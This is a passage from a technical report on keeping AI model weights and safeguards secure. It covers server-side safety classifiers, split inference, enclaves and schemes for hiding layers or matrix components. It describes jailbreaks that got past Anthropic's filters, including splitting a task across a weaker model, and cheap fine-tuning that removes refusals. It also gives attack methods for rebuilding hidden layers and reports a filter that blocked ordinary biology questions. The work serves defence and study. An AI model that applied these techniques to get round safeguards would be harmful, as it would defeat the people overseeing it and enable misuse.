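Some tools depend on something a programmer can't write, such as a laboratory, a licence or somebody's permission. Access to these can matter more than the agent software that uses it. In Liu and Han's early runs, the models could reach the web, and in 71 percent of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts they fetched the official fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the connection. A thief could also have fetched these fixes because they were public, but would have needed an account with the company if they had been in its private files.

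Laboratory access is the hardest of these to replace. Suppose a company connects its model to an automated laboratory that makes and tests the molecules the model proposes. A thief with the weights can generate proposals but must run experiments to learn which ones work. This may be a serious obstacle for a small criminal group. A rival drug company or a government already has laboratories, and other buyers can pay a contract laboratory, although they have to explain what they want made. So withholding the laboratory mainly reduces the weights' value to thieves who could not have done much with the results anyway.

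Licensed data falls in between. A fixed collection of court rulings or chemical measurements is just another document store, and someone who steals the weights is unlikely to respect a data licence. A live feed, such as share prices, protects better, but a rival firm can usually buy the same feed. Only data that the supplier sells to nobody else gives the owner a lasting advantage.

Live accounts differ from both because their value lies in permission to act. A hosted agent may be able to send a customer's email, change code in its private projects or move money. Stealing the weights gives a thief none of these permissions, and the customer can withdraw them at any time. But an agent service that holds such permissions for thousands of customers becomes a target itself. In the Fireworks AI break-in, the attacker used stored keys to get into Cursor's and Uber's systems, which probably did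 those companies more harm than the loss of a model would have. An owner can reduce this risk by giving the agent keys that expire quickly and work only for the current task.

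## Safety filters that stay on the server

Safety filters are separate programs that restrict a hosted model by screening requests and answers. The company hosting the model also checks who some of its customers are, keeps records of what they ask, and closes the accounts of customers who misuse the service. None of this is in the weights, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without these safeguards.

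### One model under two names

In June 2026 Anthropic publicly launched Claude Fable 5, with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some filters lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend networks and infrastructure. When a filter flags a request to Fable, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains. The newest versions still share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

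The two versions show how much a filter can hold back. In one Anthropic test, the September version, Mythos 5.1, ran with all safeguards off and turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, though the test left out some of the browser's usual defences. Fable 5.1 has identical weights, but its filter fired so consistently on hacking tests that Anthropic considers its performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. Someone who stole the weights would have Mythos's hacking ability, which most paying customers don't get.

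### How the filter works

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers. Its staff write a list of permitted and forbidden uses (the "constitution"), generate example conversations from it and train the filters on those. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version, which Anthropic has since adapted to catch hacking requests in Fable 5.1.

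The first stage is a probe, a small formula that uses the model's own activations to estimate, at each token the model writes, the probability that the exchange is harmful. The formula is p = σ(w · a + b), where a is the list of activations from all the layers, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Averaging over neighbouring tokens keeps a single odd word from triggering the filter. The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

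In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, a small language model fine-tuned to recognise harmful exchanges. The system then combines the two stages' scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's, and blocks the exchange if the total is too high.

Anthropic tested the filters by having people search for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get past a model's protections. The testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the table, a jailbreak counts as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

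| Version | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | High-risk breaks | Attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters, reading questions and answers separately | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter reading both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with the probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the new system adds about 1 percent to the computing needed to run a model, down from 23.7 percent for the first generation. Whether it also protects better is less certain. At the older filters' rate, testers would have found about four breaks in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none by luck about one time in nine. In an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, nobody in the paid programme found one method that worked on all eight questions. Outside the programme, however,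 experts with automated tools did find such methods against the two-stage version without the probe.

Testing before launch is little guarantee against later jailbreaks, as Fable 5 showed. Anthropic's more than 1,000 hours of paid pre-launch testing found no universal jailbreak, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Three weeks after launch, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak had prompted US export controls. By then, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases.

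Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours on the later Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working attack from Fable alone. In four sessions, however, its testers got one by asking Fable for harmless-looking pieces of work and leaving the critical steps to a weaker model.

A filter's mistakes hurt legitimate users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18 to 55.56 percent. In August the company retrained the biology filter, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

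### What a thief escapes

Disguising a request can get it past a hosted filter, but may also make it harder for the model to answer well. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two kinds of disguise on Claude Opus 4, its GPQA Diamond score fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one and 32.3 percent with the other. A thief with the weights can run the model without the hosted filter, and so can ask in plain language and avoid this loss of quality.

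A thief who runs a stolen model on private hardware also escapes monitoring, because the company has no record of the exchanges. After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic concluded that a model would mostly help a weapons project through repeated exchanges over a long time (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). On a hosted service, each exchange gives the company another chance to notice misuse. Anthropic keeps all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests.

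A good filter may make the weights more attractive to steal. If the service answered every request, a criminal could just open an account. The more reliably it refuses harmful requests, the more a criminal gains by stealing the unfiltered weights. Anthropic's distillation filter does protect the model's value against people who copy the model through its answers, but not against someone who already has the weights.

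Stolen weights retain some protection, because developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic measured this for Fable 5.1 without the hosted classifiers, using single harmful requests in seven languages. The model alone responded harmlessly 94.67 percent of the time. On Anthropic's chat site, where the server adds standing instructions to each conversation, the figure was 99.53 percent. The instructions therefore prevented about nine in ten of the model's failures, but a thief can run the model without them.

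The bare model would at first still refuse most of a thief's direct requests. But fine-tuning can remove trained refusals, and the 20-cent experiment that Gomes recounts suggests how cheap this can be. Trained refusals will therefore hinder only thieves who can run a model but can't retrain it.

### How developers plan for missing filters

Stable Diffusion, the image generator released in 2022, came with a separate safety checker that scanned finished pictures and blanked out those it classified as sexual. The checker ran on the user's own computer and the image model worked without it, so it protected people who wanted to avoid such pictures but couldn't stop anyone who wanted to make them.

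OpenAI released two open-weight language models in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Businesses that run the models may have to build their own versions of the filters that OpenAI uses with its hosted models.

To test what an attacker could do with the larger model, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy for dangerous biology and hacking, using its own training methods. OpenAI found that even this copy did not reach the level of danger it calls "High". On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to this copy without such tuning. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, a safeguard that doesn't depend on a server.

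A company worried about theft could apply the same test, asking whether it would be tolerable for the public to have a version of the model with no refusals and no filter. If so, losing the weights is mainly a commercial problem. If not, the company has to guard the weights separately, because the filter makes the service safer but doesn't make stolen weights any less dangerous.

Anthropic took this second course in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons, so it introduced measures against misuse and theft together. To limit misuse of the service, it used classifiers, monitoring and checks on customers who wanted exemptions. It also added more than 100 new security controls against theft, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that nobody could access the weights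 without a second person's approval.

Safeguards against misuse depend on keeping the weights secure. Anthropic stated that thieves could run stolen weights on their own machines and bypass its monitoring and safeguards. It added in a footnote that it might be difficult or impossible for a model with public weights to pass the required misuse tests, because fine-tuning would probably remove the safeguards easily.

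The second set was deliberately limited to stopping criminals, activists, corporate spies and most insiders, not states that target the company specifically. Anthropic's rules justified this by saying that it expected tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase such states' ability to do harm. That reasoning looks weaker for its newer models. A state that stole their weights would gain their raw capabilities. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, which the "raw capabilities" of frontier models could accelerate.

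Anthropic's 2026 documents separate safety filters from weight security. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company ran its hacking tests on the model with safeguards off, because it considers those results most relevant to its risk assessment, and then decided which filters the public version needed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by its own models inside the company, so Anthropic now treats a misbehaving model as another reason to guard the weights.

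### A model that needs its guard

An owner could try to close the gap by building a model that doesn't work without its filter. In Anthropic's system, the probe depends on the model's activations, but the model can write without the probe.

Making a model depend on a safety filter, or guard, that stays on the server would take more than an "allowed" signal. Suppose the model's answer is y = M(x, g), where x is the request and g is a signal from the guard. If g is the same for every permitted request, a thief who discovers it once can attach it to any request. If g changes with the request, the thief must predict it or fine-tune the model to work without it. How hard that is depends on how much useful information g contains. To make theft unprofitable, the guard would have to do a substantial share of the model's computing.

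At that point the missing computation protects the weights, and the owner could withhold it without filtering anything. Adding a filter would let the owner refuse harmful requests even if people had downloaded most of the model, because every request would still depend on the owner's server. However, the server would need to receive enough of each request for the filter to assess it, so users would lose much of the privacy of running a model at home.

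No system described in this section works this way. Cunningham and colleagues mention integrating the filter more closely with the model only as future work, for example by letting the filter's signals influence which tokens the model picks. That would not stop a thief who could run the model with ordinary software that ignores those signals. Designs that lock a model with a secret key come closer, but a key controls who can run the model without limiting what they ask it to do.

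Coupling would also make the filter harder to change. Anthropic replaced or retrained Fable 5's filters at least twice in the two months after launch, once to stop a jailbreak and once to let ordinary biology questions through. It also exempts some users from its classifiers. Such changes are fairly easy when the filter is separate from the model. If the model had learned to rely on the filter's exact signals, each new filter would have to reproduce them or the owner would have to retrain the model. The owner could avoid this by separating the part of the filter that screens requests from the part that produces the signals, but then an intruder on the server could copy the second part without the first.

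Server-side filters would make little difference to customers of a hosted model during an outage, since they already depend on the owner's server. When Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the June launch, customers had to wait or use another model. Both models were back by July 1, so the interruption lasted no more than about three weeks.

Coupling would bring that same risk to people who chose to run their own copy of a model. A guard that works 99.9 percent of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. A hospital could keep a weaker, independent model for those hours, but it would need a permanent replacement if the owner went bankrupt or stopped supporting the guard.

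## Keeping some of a network's layers out of reach

A guard that did a substantial share of the model's computing would in effect be a few of the model's own layers running on the owner's server. Split inference does this directly. The user's machine runs most of the layers and the owner's server runs the rest, so anyone who copies the user's part gets a network with layers missing. Two detailed studies of this approach seem to contradict each other. One found that an attacker could replace almost any set of missing layers with very few queries, and the other found that hiding two layers out of 80 protected a model as well as hiding all of them. The most likely explanation is that the two attackers started with different things in place of the missing layers.

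### The cost of a round trip

Suppose a language model has 80 layers and the owner keeps the top two, the ones nearest the output. The two machines write a reply like this:

1. The user's machine runs the prompt through the first 78 layers and sends the resulting activations to the server.
2. The server runs the last two layers, picks a token and sends it back.
3. The user's machine runs the new token through its 78 layers and sends the activations for that token.
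4. The machines repeat steps 2 and 3 until the reply is complete.

Each machine stores its own intermediate results for the earlier tokens, so only the newest token's activations have to be sent between them. But the user's machine can't start processing a token until the server has picked it, so every token needs its own round trip.

The two machines exchange a modest amount of data, but the delay is a bigger problem. Llama2-70B, a language model that Meta published in 2023, passes 8,192 activations per token from one layer to the next. At two bytes each, one crossing takes 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, or about 16 kilobytes, so a reply of 500 tokens takes about 8 megabytes. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, 500 of them add 25 seconds to the reply, however fast the two machines are.

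Some services couldn't tolerate that delay. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026), which covers models that organisations run on their own hardware, lists target speeds for a hospital using a model with 7 or 8 billion weights. The time between tokens should be at most 200 milliseconds for sorting incoming patients and 50 milliseconds for writing records. A 50-millisecond round trip would use up the entire limit for writing records, leaving no time for computation. A small model on the user's machine could reduce the number of trips by predicting several tokens ahead, which the full system could then check all at once.

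The delay also means that a distant server can realistically hold only one unbroken block of layers. Each additional block adds another round trip per token. If the owner kept a small piece of all 80 layers on the server, every token would need 80 trips, or four seconds, and the 500-token reply would take more than half an hour.

### Moving the hidden layers into the user's machine

Much of the research therefore puts the withheld layers in an enclave inside the user's own computer. In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) measured 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds to move a block of activations from the graphics processor to the main processor, which runs the enclave. That is about 200 times faster than a 50-millisecond round trip to a server, so the owner can leave many gaps in the released network without adding much delay. The model also works without an internet connection, and the user's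 data stays on the user's computer.

Enclaves, however, compute slowly. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that running a network entirely inside one slows it by up to 50 times. Some graphics processors have a protected mode of their own, but in June 2024 the Nvidia H100, which has it, cost about $30,000, while a fast gaming card without it cost less than $2,000. This is why the network is split, with the enclave holding the secret part and an ordinary graphics processor doing the heavy arithmetic, which the machine's owner can observe.

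Nayan and colleagues tested such a split on a small four-layer model built like Meta's LLaMA-2. The model took 57 milliseconds per token on the graphics processor alone, 553 in the enclave alone and 118 with the work divided between them. So the protection roughly doubled the time per token, a slowdown many users would accept.

An enclave gives the owner less control than a server does. An enclave in a thief's possession may keep answering queries as long as the machine runs, unless the owner has built in an expiry date or a regular online check. Attackers have also extracted secrets from enclaves through side channels, such as variations in timing. The main experiments below assume that the enclave itself is secure.

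### How an attacker fills the gap

Write the full system as y = C(H(A(x))), where x is the input, A is the exposed layers before the gap, H is the hidden layers and C is the exposed layers after it. If the owner hides the first or last layers, A or C is empty. The usual attack has four steps:

1. Work out the shape of the missing layers, usually from the exposed ones and from similar public models.
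2. Put substitute layers S of that shape in the gap, which gives a surrogate model C(S(A(x))).
3. Send inputs to the full system and record its answers.
4. Train the surrogate until its answers match, adjusting either S alone or the exposed layers as well.

The attacker can do better if activations pass into and out of H undisguised. Each transfer then reveals either H's input or its output, and the attacker can train S to turn one into the other. In Llama2-70B, a transfer would reveal 8,192 numbers, whereas an ordinary answer reveals one token at a time.

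*Model Rake* (2025) shows that an attacker can train effective substitutes for layers it cannot access. It studies split learning, in which several organisations train a model together. Each keeps the bottom layers that process its own records, and a central server holds the top layers. In the attack, the server trained substitutes for the bottom layers on the activations it received. The resulting surrogate was right 78.99 percent of the time, compared with 80.41 percent for the real system.

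*Model Rake* proposes giving each organisation two bottom models that produce very different activations, and a secret rule that assigns each record to one of them. An attacker who trains a single substitute model then gets something close to the average of the two, which resembles neither. The attacker's accuracy fell to 36.87 percent, while the real system still scored 80.34 percent. But an attacker who knew about the defence might be able to sort the activations into two groups first and copy just one of the models.

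### Five ways of choosing what to hide

In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) reviewed designs that split a network between an enclave and a graphics processor, and found five ways of choosing which part to hide in the enclave. They tested one published scheme of each kind on all 12 combinations of three image classifiers and four sets of pictures. For each classifier, the owner had fine-tuned a public model on private pictures, as companies often do.

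The attacker built a surrogate from a public model of the same design, copying in every weight the scheme exposed and keeping the public weights for the rest. The attacker then asked the protected system to label some pictures and trained the surrogate on the labels. The number of queries was less than 1 percent of the number of training pictures. For CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 50,000 training pictures in 100 categories, that allows fewer than 500 queries, or about five per category.

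The table gives the surrogate's accuracy as a multiple of the accuracy the same attacker achieved when the enclave hid the whole model. The last column shows one of the 12 combinations, the ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-100.

| What the enclave hides | Scheme | Average multiple | Surrogate's accuracy, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 4.28 | 81.6% |
| The last layer | DarkneTZ | 3.92 | 70.1% |
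| The first four layers | Serdab | 4.03 | 78.0% |
| The largest 1% of the weights | Magnitude | 3.91 | 74.8% |
| A random 20% of the layers | SOTER | 3.76 | 79.3% |
| The simple functions between matrices, with the matrices disguised | ShadowNet | 4.28 | 78.5% |
| Everything | Whole model in the enclave | 1.00 | 15.4% |

The paper's introduction gives the range as 3.76 to 3.92, compared with 4.24 when everything is exposed. That range excludes Serdab and ShadowNet, the two schemes that did worst. ShadowNet did no better on average than no protection, because the attacker used the public model to undo 95 percent of the disguise. Later designs disguise the weights more carefully, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks one of them.

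The attacker used only the final labels and no activations from the boundary, so these results probably understate what a determined thief could do. Using the exposed weights, an attacker could also judge whether a given picture was in the private training set with about 58 to 70 percent accuracy, depending on the scheme, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

Hiding more of the network didn't help much until the owner had hidden nearly all of it. The four schemes with an adjustable hidden part had to run, on average, 82 to 95 percent of the computation in the enclave before the attack did no better than it would against a fully hidden network. The amount needed was also hard to predict. For the classifier AlexNet, hiding later layers that made up 39 percent of the computation was enough on two of the image datasets, but the other two required hiding 100 percent. An owner would have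 to attack each new model to find out how much to hide, and with averages that high might as well hide everything.

Li and colleagues, many of them from the same team, later repeated the tests with two more classifiers. The multiples ranged from 3.85 to 4.56, compared with 4.57 when nothing was hidden.

### Splitting before training

All five schemes train the model first and then decide what to hide, but fine-tuning on private data changes weights throughout the network. If a layer of the public model has weights W, the same layer of the private model has weights W + Δ, where Δ is usually small. An owner who hides four layers hides the Δ of those four and publishes the Δ of all the others. An attacker can read the published changes and use the public W as a close approximation of each hidden layer.

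Zhang and colleagues designed a scheme called TEESlice that splits the model before training it on private data, rather than after. The owner freezes a public model, attaches small extra layers called slices, and trains only the slices on the private data. The owner then puts the slices in the enclave. The graphics processor holds only matrices from the public model, so a thief who copies them gets nothing that wasn't already public.

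The slices have to be small enough for a slow enclave. Training starts with many slices, each one-eighteenth the size of the layer it accompanies, and assigns each an importance score. The software repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within about 1 percent of the ordinary fine-tuned model's.

The activations passing between the slices and the public layers would reveal what the slices do, so the enclave masks them. It adds a list of random numbers r to the activations h before sending them out. The graphics processor multiplies the sum by the public matrix W and returns W(h + r) = Wh + Wr. The enclave then subtracts Wr, which the owner or the enclave computed in advance, to get Wh. The actual system does this arithmetic on whole numbers, keeping only the remainders after division by a large prime. A separate check lets the enclave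 detect false results from the graphics processor without redoing the multiplication.

The random numbers must be fresh each time. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes a full recovery of the weights from a related type of system that saved time by building its masks from a fixed set of noise values.

The surrogate was 1.23 times as accurate against TEESlice as against a fully hidden model, compared with at least 3.76 times as accurate against the older schemes. In the ResNet18 example, its accuracy was only 10.9 percent. Zhang and colleagues also gave the attacker as many as 30,000 labelled pictures and found no significant difference between TEESlice and full hiding. An attacker can still try to copy the whole system from its answers, but the exposed part helps very little.

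TEESlice's overhead is moderate. On average, the enclave did 4.95 percent of the computation. On a desktop computer, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 pictures per second, on average 18.37 times as fast as running the whole model in the enclave. Unprotected models processed 103 to 495, so the protection slowed them by a factor of 1.4 to 12. The graphics processor accounted for only about 3 percent of the running time, and the enclave's work and moving data in and out of it took the rest. Accuracy barely changed on average, though ResNet18 lost about three points on CIFAR-100.

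Language models are a harder case. Zhang and colleagues tested TEESlice on BART, an older and fairly small language model, using three text-classification tasks. The surrogate averaged 55.5 percent, compared with 56.1 percent when the whole model was hidden and 81.5 percent when all of it was exposed.

For larger models, Li and colleagues make the slices with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. LoRA keeps a matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, giving W + BA, so only B and A need training. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4 percent of the number in W, which is small enough to fit easily in an enclave.

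But the masking trick fails in attention, the step in which each token draws on the earlier ones, because the model multiplies two sets of activations, q and k, by each other. If the enclave masks them by adding r and s, the graphics processor returns (q + r)(k + s) = qk + qs + rk + rs. The enclave can compute rs in advance, but qs and rk depend on the user's text, and computing them takes as much work as the original multiplication. Li and colleagues replace some of the attention steps with a simpler kind that multiplies activations only by fixed weights. The simpler kind is less accurate, so they use training to determine which layers can use it. An owner who does this has to retrain parts of the public model as well as add slices to it.

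TEESlice suits a firm that adapts somebody else's open model to its own private data, such as a bank with years of fraud records. The slices contain whatever the model learned from those records, and a thief without similar records can't easily recreate the slices. TEESlice does much less for a developer that has spent $100 million training the underlying model, because the design exposes that model.

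### Hiding the first layers of a language model

*A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses that developer's problem. Huang, Li and colleagues consider selling a language model to customers, such as government agencies, who refuse to send their data to an outside server. The customer gets most of the layers to run and fine-tune, and secure hardware holds the rest. Their method, SOLID, hides a few of the bottom layers, the ones nearest the input.

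They measure an attack by its distillation ratio:

R = (surrogate's score on a test) ÷ (original model's score on the same test)

R is a percentage averaged over a range of tests, and 100 means the surrogate is as good as the original. A surrogate that has learned nothing useful still averages about 22, so that is a better baseline than zero. It scores this high because several of the tests are multiple-choice. Guessing on a two-choice test gives a score of 50, for example, and if the original scored 80, the ratio is above 60.

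Huang and colleagues tried three attacks, each of which replaced the hidden layers with randomly initialized substitutes. FT-all trains the whole surrogate, including the exposed layers, on the victim's answers. FT-closed trains only the substitute layers. SEM trains the substitutes to reproduce the activations that come out of the hidden part. Each attack used 51,000 examples, half from practice questions for MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and half from Alpaca, the instruction dataset used to train the Stanford model of the same name.

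These are the results of FT-all on the chat version of Llama2-70B, which has 80 layers:

| Test | Original | All layers hidden | Bottom two hidden | Top two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, everyday physics with two choices | 80.7 | 50.8 | 50.5 | 79.1 |
| MMLU, general knowledge with four choices | 63.1 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 63.6 |
| TriviaQA, trivia without choices | 73.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.7 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 53.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
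| HumanEval, programming | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| Average distillation ratio | 100 | 22.55 | 21.73 | 74.94 |

When the top two layers were hidden, the attacker recovered about three quarters of the model's performance. The MMLU score slightly exceeded the original's, no doubt helped by the practice questions in the attack set, but the attacker recovered only about half of the performance in mathematics and programming. The attacker recovered nothing when the bottom two layers were hidden instead. The surrogate scored at chance level on the multiple-choice tests and failed everything else, as it did when all 80 layers were hidden. FT-closed and SEM did no better against the bottom layers.

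The result for the top layers fits the cheap repair of Chameleon's last layer.

Hiding the bottom layers also left the model easy to customise. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the version with two hidden layers scored 62.4, compared with 64.1 for a fully open one. On legal questions the scores were 93.9 and 94.2.

It is less clear how strong the attacks were. FT-all and FT-closed used a learning rate of 0.00002, which suits small adjustments to a model that already works. The learning rate limits how far each training step moves a weight, and training on Llama2-70B lasted about 1,200 steps, with the rate falling towards zero. Even if every step had pushed a weight in the same direction, it would have moved by only about 0.012, roughly the typical size of its random starting value. Layers that start out random need to change more than that. SEM used a rate 7.5 times higher and made 30 passes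 through the examples but also failed, so the settings can't fully explain the failures. Huang and colleagues also increased the attack set to 500,000 examples for the smaller Llama2-7B, and the ratio rose only from 25.1 to 25.5.

Because SOLID protects the bottom layers, they almost have to run in an enclave or on some other secure device on the customer's premises. If a distant server held them, the customer would have to send it the full prompt, which these customers refuse to do. A server holding the top layers would receive only activations, but these can also leak private text, and attackers can replace the top layers more easily than any others.

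### Why the position of the gap matters

Huang and colleagues then hid one layer at a time in Llama2-7B, which has 32. For this test they averaged the scores before dividing, so the ratio for a fully hidden model is 31.4 instead of about 25. Hiding any one of the layers they tried in the first half of the network had about the same effect as hiding everything. Hiding later layers gave less protection, with the ratio rising to 37 for layer 16, 51 for layer 20, 69 for layer 24 and 86 for layer 30. They call the point where protection starts to weaken the transition layer.

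Their theorem offers an explanation. At any layer, the activations for a text form a table with one row per token. Part of this table is the same in every row, and the rest distinguishes the tokens from one another. In the theorem's simplified network, each layer doubles the common part but multiplies the differences by at most 1 + β, where β is between 0 and 1. If a wrong layer adds something to the common part and many layers follow, the doubling makes the common part far larger than the differences, and every token ends up with the same output. A wrong layer near the end has less of this effect because fewer layers follow it.

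The transition comes a fraction α* = log₂(2 ÷ (1 + β)) of the way through the network. If β were 0.5, α* would be about 0.415, or layer 33 in an 80-layer network. Below that depth, almost any substitute makes the outputs collapse into one another as the number of layers grows without limit. Above it, the theorem shows only that in some networks no substitute causes a collapse.

The theorem assumes a greatly simplified network with infinitely many layers and a limit on the size of its attention matrices. The network has only a stripped-down form of attention, without the feed-forward matrices that hold most of a real model's weights or the steps that keep activations from growing. Taken literally, the theorem implies that almost any small error in an early layer would ruin a very deep model, which is hard to square with developers' routine practice of rounding off the weights of every layer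 to save memory. Huang and colleagues did this to Llama2-70B when they tested customisation. The theorem is better read as a reason why a completely wrong layer does more damage early in a model than late.

The position of the transition also varies a lot in practice. In Mistral-7B, which also has 32 layers, it came at about layer 24. Phi-2, a smaller model from Microsoft, was well protected only when its first two layers were hidden. Moving the gap up by two layers nearly doubled the ratio, from 29 to 56. In OPT-350M, the smallest model tested, hiding layers in the middle worked best. An owner therefore has to test each model, as with the older schemes.

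SOLID includes a shortcut for choosing how many layers to hide. It fills the hidden layers with random numbers and measures how badly the model then predicts text, a score called the distillation difficulty. This requires no training. The owner hides more layers, starting from the bottom, until the difficulty is within 5 percent of its value with every layer hidden. In Llama2-7B the difficulty tracked the distillation ratio closely, with a correlation of −0.98, but it failed on OPT-350M, where the correlation was only −0.33.

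### What the attacker puts in the gap

When Zhang and colleagues hid the first four layers of image classifiers, the attacker recovered almost everything, but when Huang and colleagues hid the first two layers of a language model, the attacker recovered nothing. Language models are much deeper than these classifiers and do a harder task, which may explain some of the difference. The attackers also replaced the hidden layers differently. Zhang's attacker started with layers from a public model similar to the one the victim model was built from, while Huang's started with random numbers.

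Before sending any queries, the first attacker already had W, a usable approximation of the hidden weights, and was missing only the small change Δ. The second had to learn W + Δ from scratch. Training a few layers this way takes far more data than learning a small correction, and the surrogate can't get anything right until the substitute layers produce activations that the later layers can use.

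The Llama2-70B experiment used a chat model that Meta had made by fine-tuning a base model it also published. A real thief who obtained the chat model without its bottom two layers could replace them with the same two layers from the base model. This would probably restore most of the model's abilities without any queries or training. The owner couldn't detect this risk from SOLID's distillation difficulty, which measures how badly the model performs when random layers replace the missing ones.

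The replica of Kyutai's withheld voice component had a similar head start, because its builder began with an encoder that Kyutai had already published.

Hiding some of the layers is therefore almost useless for a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model in the usual way, whichever layers it hides. Keeping the original model's name secret wouldn't help much, because fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their old values. A thief could quickly identify the original by comparing the exposed layers with popular open models. The company would do better to freeze the open model and hide everything it adds, as TEESlice does. The protection then depends on how hard it is to match the private data used to train the additions, since a thief with equally good data could train new ones.

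A developer that trains its own model from scratch is in a stronger position, and hiding the early layers may well stop a thief who has only a small budget. Whether it would stop one with a larger budget is unknown. The largest dataset used in the attacks has 500,000 examples of at most 512 tokens each, or at most 256 million tokens in total, while Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion. A thief can also get more training data without querying the full system, by using ordinary internet text to train the substitute layers to predict the next word while keeping the exposed layers frozen.

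Training two substitute layers of Llama2-70B on 10 billion tokens would take roughly 6,000 hours on an A100 GPU, or about $15,000 at the same rental price as the Chameleon repair. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it might fail. But if a few times that amount were enough, the model would be another System A.

Even when hidden layers are hard to reconstruct, withholding them protects a model less once a related version is public. A developer might hide the bottom layers of one version and later publish an earlier version in full, perhaps because it no longer seems worth protecting. If the newer model was made by further training the older one, the published layers may work in place of the hidden ones. A thief who kept a copy of the exposed part could then use them to restore a working model years after the theft. The developer therefore has to keep the corresponding layers of every related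 version secret for as long as the hidden layers need protection.

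## Splitting the weights mathematically

An owner can also split each protected weight matrix into a small part that the owner keeps and a large part that anyone may copy. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), the best-known design of this kind, was developed by Microsoft researchers. It divides a language model between a secure server and a cheap device that a thief might control, such as a laptop. Related designs expose every matrix whole but disguised, and an enclave corrects the results.

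### Taking a matrix apart

Singular value decomposition rewrites a matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, called components, ordered from largest to smallest. Here is a small example, with a semicolon between the rows:

(11 9; 9 11) = (10 10; 10 10) + (1 −1; −1 1)

Each component has the form σuvᵀ. It measures how far the input points in the direction v, multiplies the result by σ (the singular value), and gives an output in the direction u. In the first component, σ is 20, and u and v are both (1, 1) scaled to length one. In the second, σ is 2, and u and v are both (1, −1), also scaled to length one.

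For the input (2, 1), the whole matrix gives (31, 29). The first component alone gives (30, 30), which is close to that result, and the second gives (1, −1), which is useless. SLIP would keep the first component on the server and expose the second.

A matrix in a real model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and so up to 4,096 components. Refael and colleagues found that withholding the largest 50 was enough for their purposes. Storing those 50 takes about 410,000 numbers, or 2.4 percent of the 16.8 million in the matrix. The exposed remainder is still a full-sized matrix, so the device does nearly all the multiplication.

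Withholding only one component doesn't work. The directions of different components are always at right angles, so a thief who sees (1, −1) in the example knows the missing direction is (1, 1). The thief then needs only the missing component's size, 20, which a few queries would reveal. Refael and colleagues show that the same attack works on matrices of any size if only one component is missing.

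### Hiding the exchange

A layer's weights W can be split into a part K that the server keeps and an exposed part E on the device, so that W = K + E. The layer turns its input a into f(Wa), which equals f(Ka + Ea). The server could send a to the device, get Ea back, add Ka and apply f. This gives exactly the right answer, but the device would see the input to one layer and then the input to the next. A thief who recorded enough of these pairs could treat them as linear equations and solve for W.

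SLIP therefore masks the activations, much as TEESlice does. The server sends a + r instead of a. It then subtracts Er, which it computed in advance, from the device's reply, adds Ka, and applies f.

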